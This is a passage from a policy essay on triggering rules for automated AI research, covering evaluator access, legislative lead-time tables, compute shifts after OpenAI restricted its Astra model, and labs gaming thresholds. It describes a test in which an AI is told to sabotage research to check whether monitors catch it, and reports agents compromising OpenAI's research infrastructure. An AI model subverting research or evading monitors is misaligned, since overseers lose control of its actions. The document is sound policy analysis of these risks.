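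That assessment also suggests that outside checks are practical at several companies at once. However, METR's later work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a delay that long before every new model would in effect limit research. To shorten that delay, evaluators would need permanent access so that they could prepare while a model was still in training.

Chan and colleagues describe two things such a check could include. The first is an experiment in which an AI system is told to sabotage research in a closed copy of the lab's systems, to see how often the lab's monitors catch it. The experiment is limited because a model might sabotage research differently when acting on its own. The second is a list of the actions that agents may take without a person's approval.

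**Limits on research.** No lab is known to have met both conditions. Anthropic's pace is below the threshold, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 3. In June, METR also doubted that Mythos 5 could reliably automate even projects lasting several weeks.

The control condition is easier to meet. OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which would count as subverting real research. Only the measurement of speed therefore keeps OpenAI below the strictest level.

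A government must start drafting a law before it has that measurement. Suppose models are now improving at twice the old pace, as METR estimated in October 2026. If the pace doubles again within a year, it will reach three times the old pace in about May 2027. If it instead rises by half the old pace each year, it will reach that level in October 2028. The table gives the decision points for both cases.

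| Lead time | Latest start if the pace triples by May 2027 | Latest start if it triples by October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | May 2025 | October 2026 |
| 12 months | May 2026 | October 2027 |
| 6 months | November 2026 | April 2028 |
| 3 months | February 2027 | July 2028 |

By December 2026, a government that needs 24 months has missed both dates. Neither case is a prediction, and progress could slow down. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or researchers could run into bottlenecks.

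Legislators can shorten the lead time by passing the law before they need it. They could agree on the limits now, name the readings that would bring them into force, and let an agency activate them within weeks. The agency would also need staff and access to the labs beforehand. The law could let the limits lapse after six months unless the agency renewed them, which would limit the harm from a false alarm.

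### What happens when a lab restricts one model

A limit on automated research could apply to a particular model or to the research as a whole. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests this choice matters a great deal. On August 7, OpenAI restricted researchers to running its new Astra model in higher-security environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks.

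In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent. The amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. The next table sets the total before the restriction at 100.

| Computing power for reinforcement learning | Before August 7 restrictions | The week after |
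|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.6 | 87.4 |
| Total | 100 | 97.8 |

So a restriction that cut work on one class of models by more than half reduced the total by only about 2 percent. Researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the computing power they could no longer use on Astra. OpenAI concluded that computing power remains valuable under new controls and will naturally go to other research.

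OpenAI imposed the restriction for security, not to slow its research, so it wasn't a failure. One week of data is too little to show whether work on the other models was as productive. But a government that wanted to slow automated research would achieve little by restricting only the best model, because a lab could carry on with the next best. The government would have to limit the total computing power that agents may use for research without human approval, whichever models they run on.

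Regulators could also influence where the freed computing power goes. Between July 20 and August 6, under an earlier set of restrictions, most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments went to testing safety and security improvements. A rule could require something similar, letting a lab keep using its chips as long as it used them to make its systems easier to control. But Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure than capability. A lab could call a project safety research and still learn how to build a stronger model from it.

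### Gaming the thresholds

Once a number triggers a legal duty, companies have a reason to keep it low. A lab could describe AI-led tasks as collaborations, hold back its best results, or calculate a trend in whichever way gives the lowest number.

The choice of method can matter more than the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own estimates of how much faster its models were improving when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026. If the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86 and just short of a doubling. If the same scores are used but the trend starts with Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos Preview, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

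A law should therefore fix the method in advance, including the starting date, the tests and the shortest period that counts as a trend. The ladder's six-month requirement would rule out a trend based on two models released two months apart. Combining signposts from different sources also makes gaming harder, because a lab would have to distort all of them consistently.

Some ways of gaming a threshold would be harmless or even useful. If a lab stayed below the threshold by having people approve more of its agents' decisions, the rule would achieve part of its purpose without taking effect. Regulators would need to inspect a sample of tasks to catch labs that had only relabeled the same work.

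### Productivity is not danger

A lab with very productive researchers may still be building safe systems. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 models may have crossed its early warning threshold even though METR considered their catastrophic risk low. Faster research can also help people defend themselves. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and protecting critical infrastructure. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether acceleration would be good or bad overall.

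This is a good reason not to limit research on the basis of high productivity alone, and the ladder's strictest level also requires evidence of weak control. But it doesn't justify ignoring productivity, because faster progress leaves less time to respond to any danger. Disclosure and outside checks are reasonable responses to that loss of time, even if today's models are safe. They also produce the evidence that would show whether a limit is necessary.

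### Work that moves elsewhere

Limits in one country may send research to another. Toner and colleagues note that a company may be able to escape the EU's AI Act by using a model internally outside the EU. A company with data centers in several countries could shift its research across borders, much as OpenAI's researchers shifted their chips to unrestricted models within a week.

The objection is much weaker against disclosure rules, because a government can require disclosure from any company that sells AI in its market. It is strongest against limits on research, which burden a lab more and give it a better reason to move. Those limits would work best if the few countries with leading labs adopted the same trigger. Toner and colleagues also expect a lab's gains from automated research to depend on its computing power, so the United States and its allies could use chip controls to slow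 competitors. This would give them some leverage in negotiations, but it would not help a small country acting alone.

### Signs that come too late

Thresholds could also fail because the clearest evidence comes last. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of research. A lab can't fully automate its research until AI can do the hardest tasks, and there may be little evidence of progress on those until shortly before full automation. When they wrote, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or setting direction.

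They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one kind of task to the next. If AI took three years to master engineering and one year to master experiments, a regulator should not expect several years' warning before it masters ideas. This guide would be rough because it relies on very few steps, but it would give earlier warning than waiting for AI to direct research.

A low threshold also gives more time. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it, and a law that took effect only at full automation would have the same flaw. But a low threshold causes more false alarms, which are acceptable for disclosure but not for a ban. For limits on research, passing the law early is better than lowering the threshold, because the government can then act quickly on strong evidence.

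### Resilience without triggers

People who expect gradual change would rather make society resilient than restrict AI when a measurement gets too high. Stronger defenses against cyberattacks are useful whether or not AI research speeds up, so governments can build them without deciding which signpost to believe. Toner and colleagues, who include people with very different expectations, also recommend resilience as a policy governments are unlikely to regret. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

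Governments should start on resilience now, without waiting for a trigger. But replacing old software in hospitals and power stations takes years, and if AI research accelerates, attackers will get better tools during those years. A government that relied on resilience alone would still need the same signposts to tell whether its defenses would be ready in time.

The danger of hasty restrictions is also a reason to write restrictions in advance. Legislators who draft a limit in a calm period can consult researchers, define the terms and test how the agency would apply it. Toner and colleagues recommend "break-glass" plans for a sudden jump in capabilities. One such plan would be a limit that takes effect only if agreed readings arrive, which would never happen if AI progress stayed gradual.
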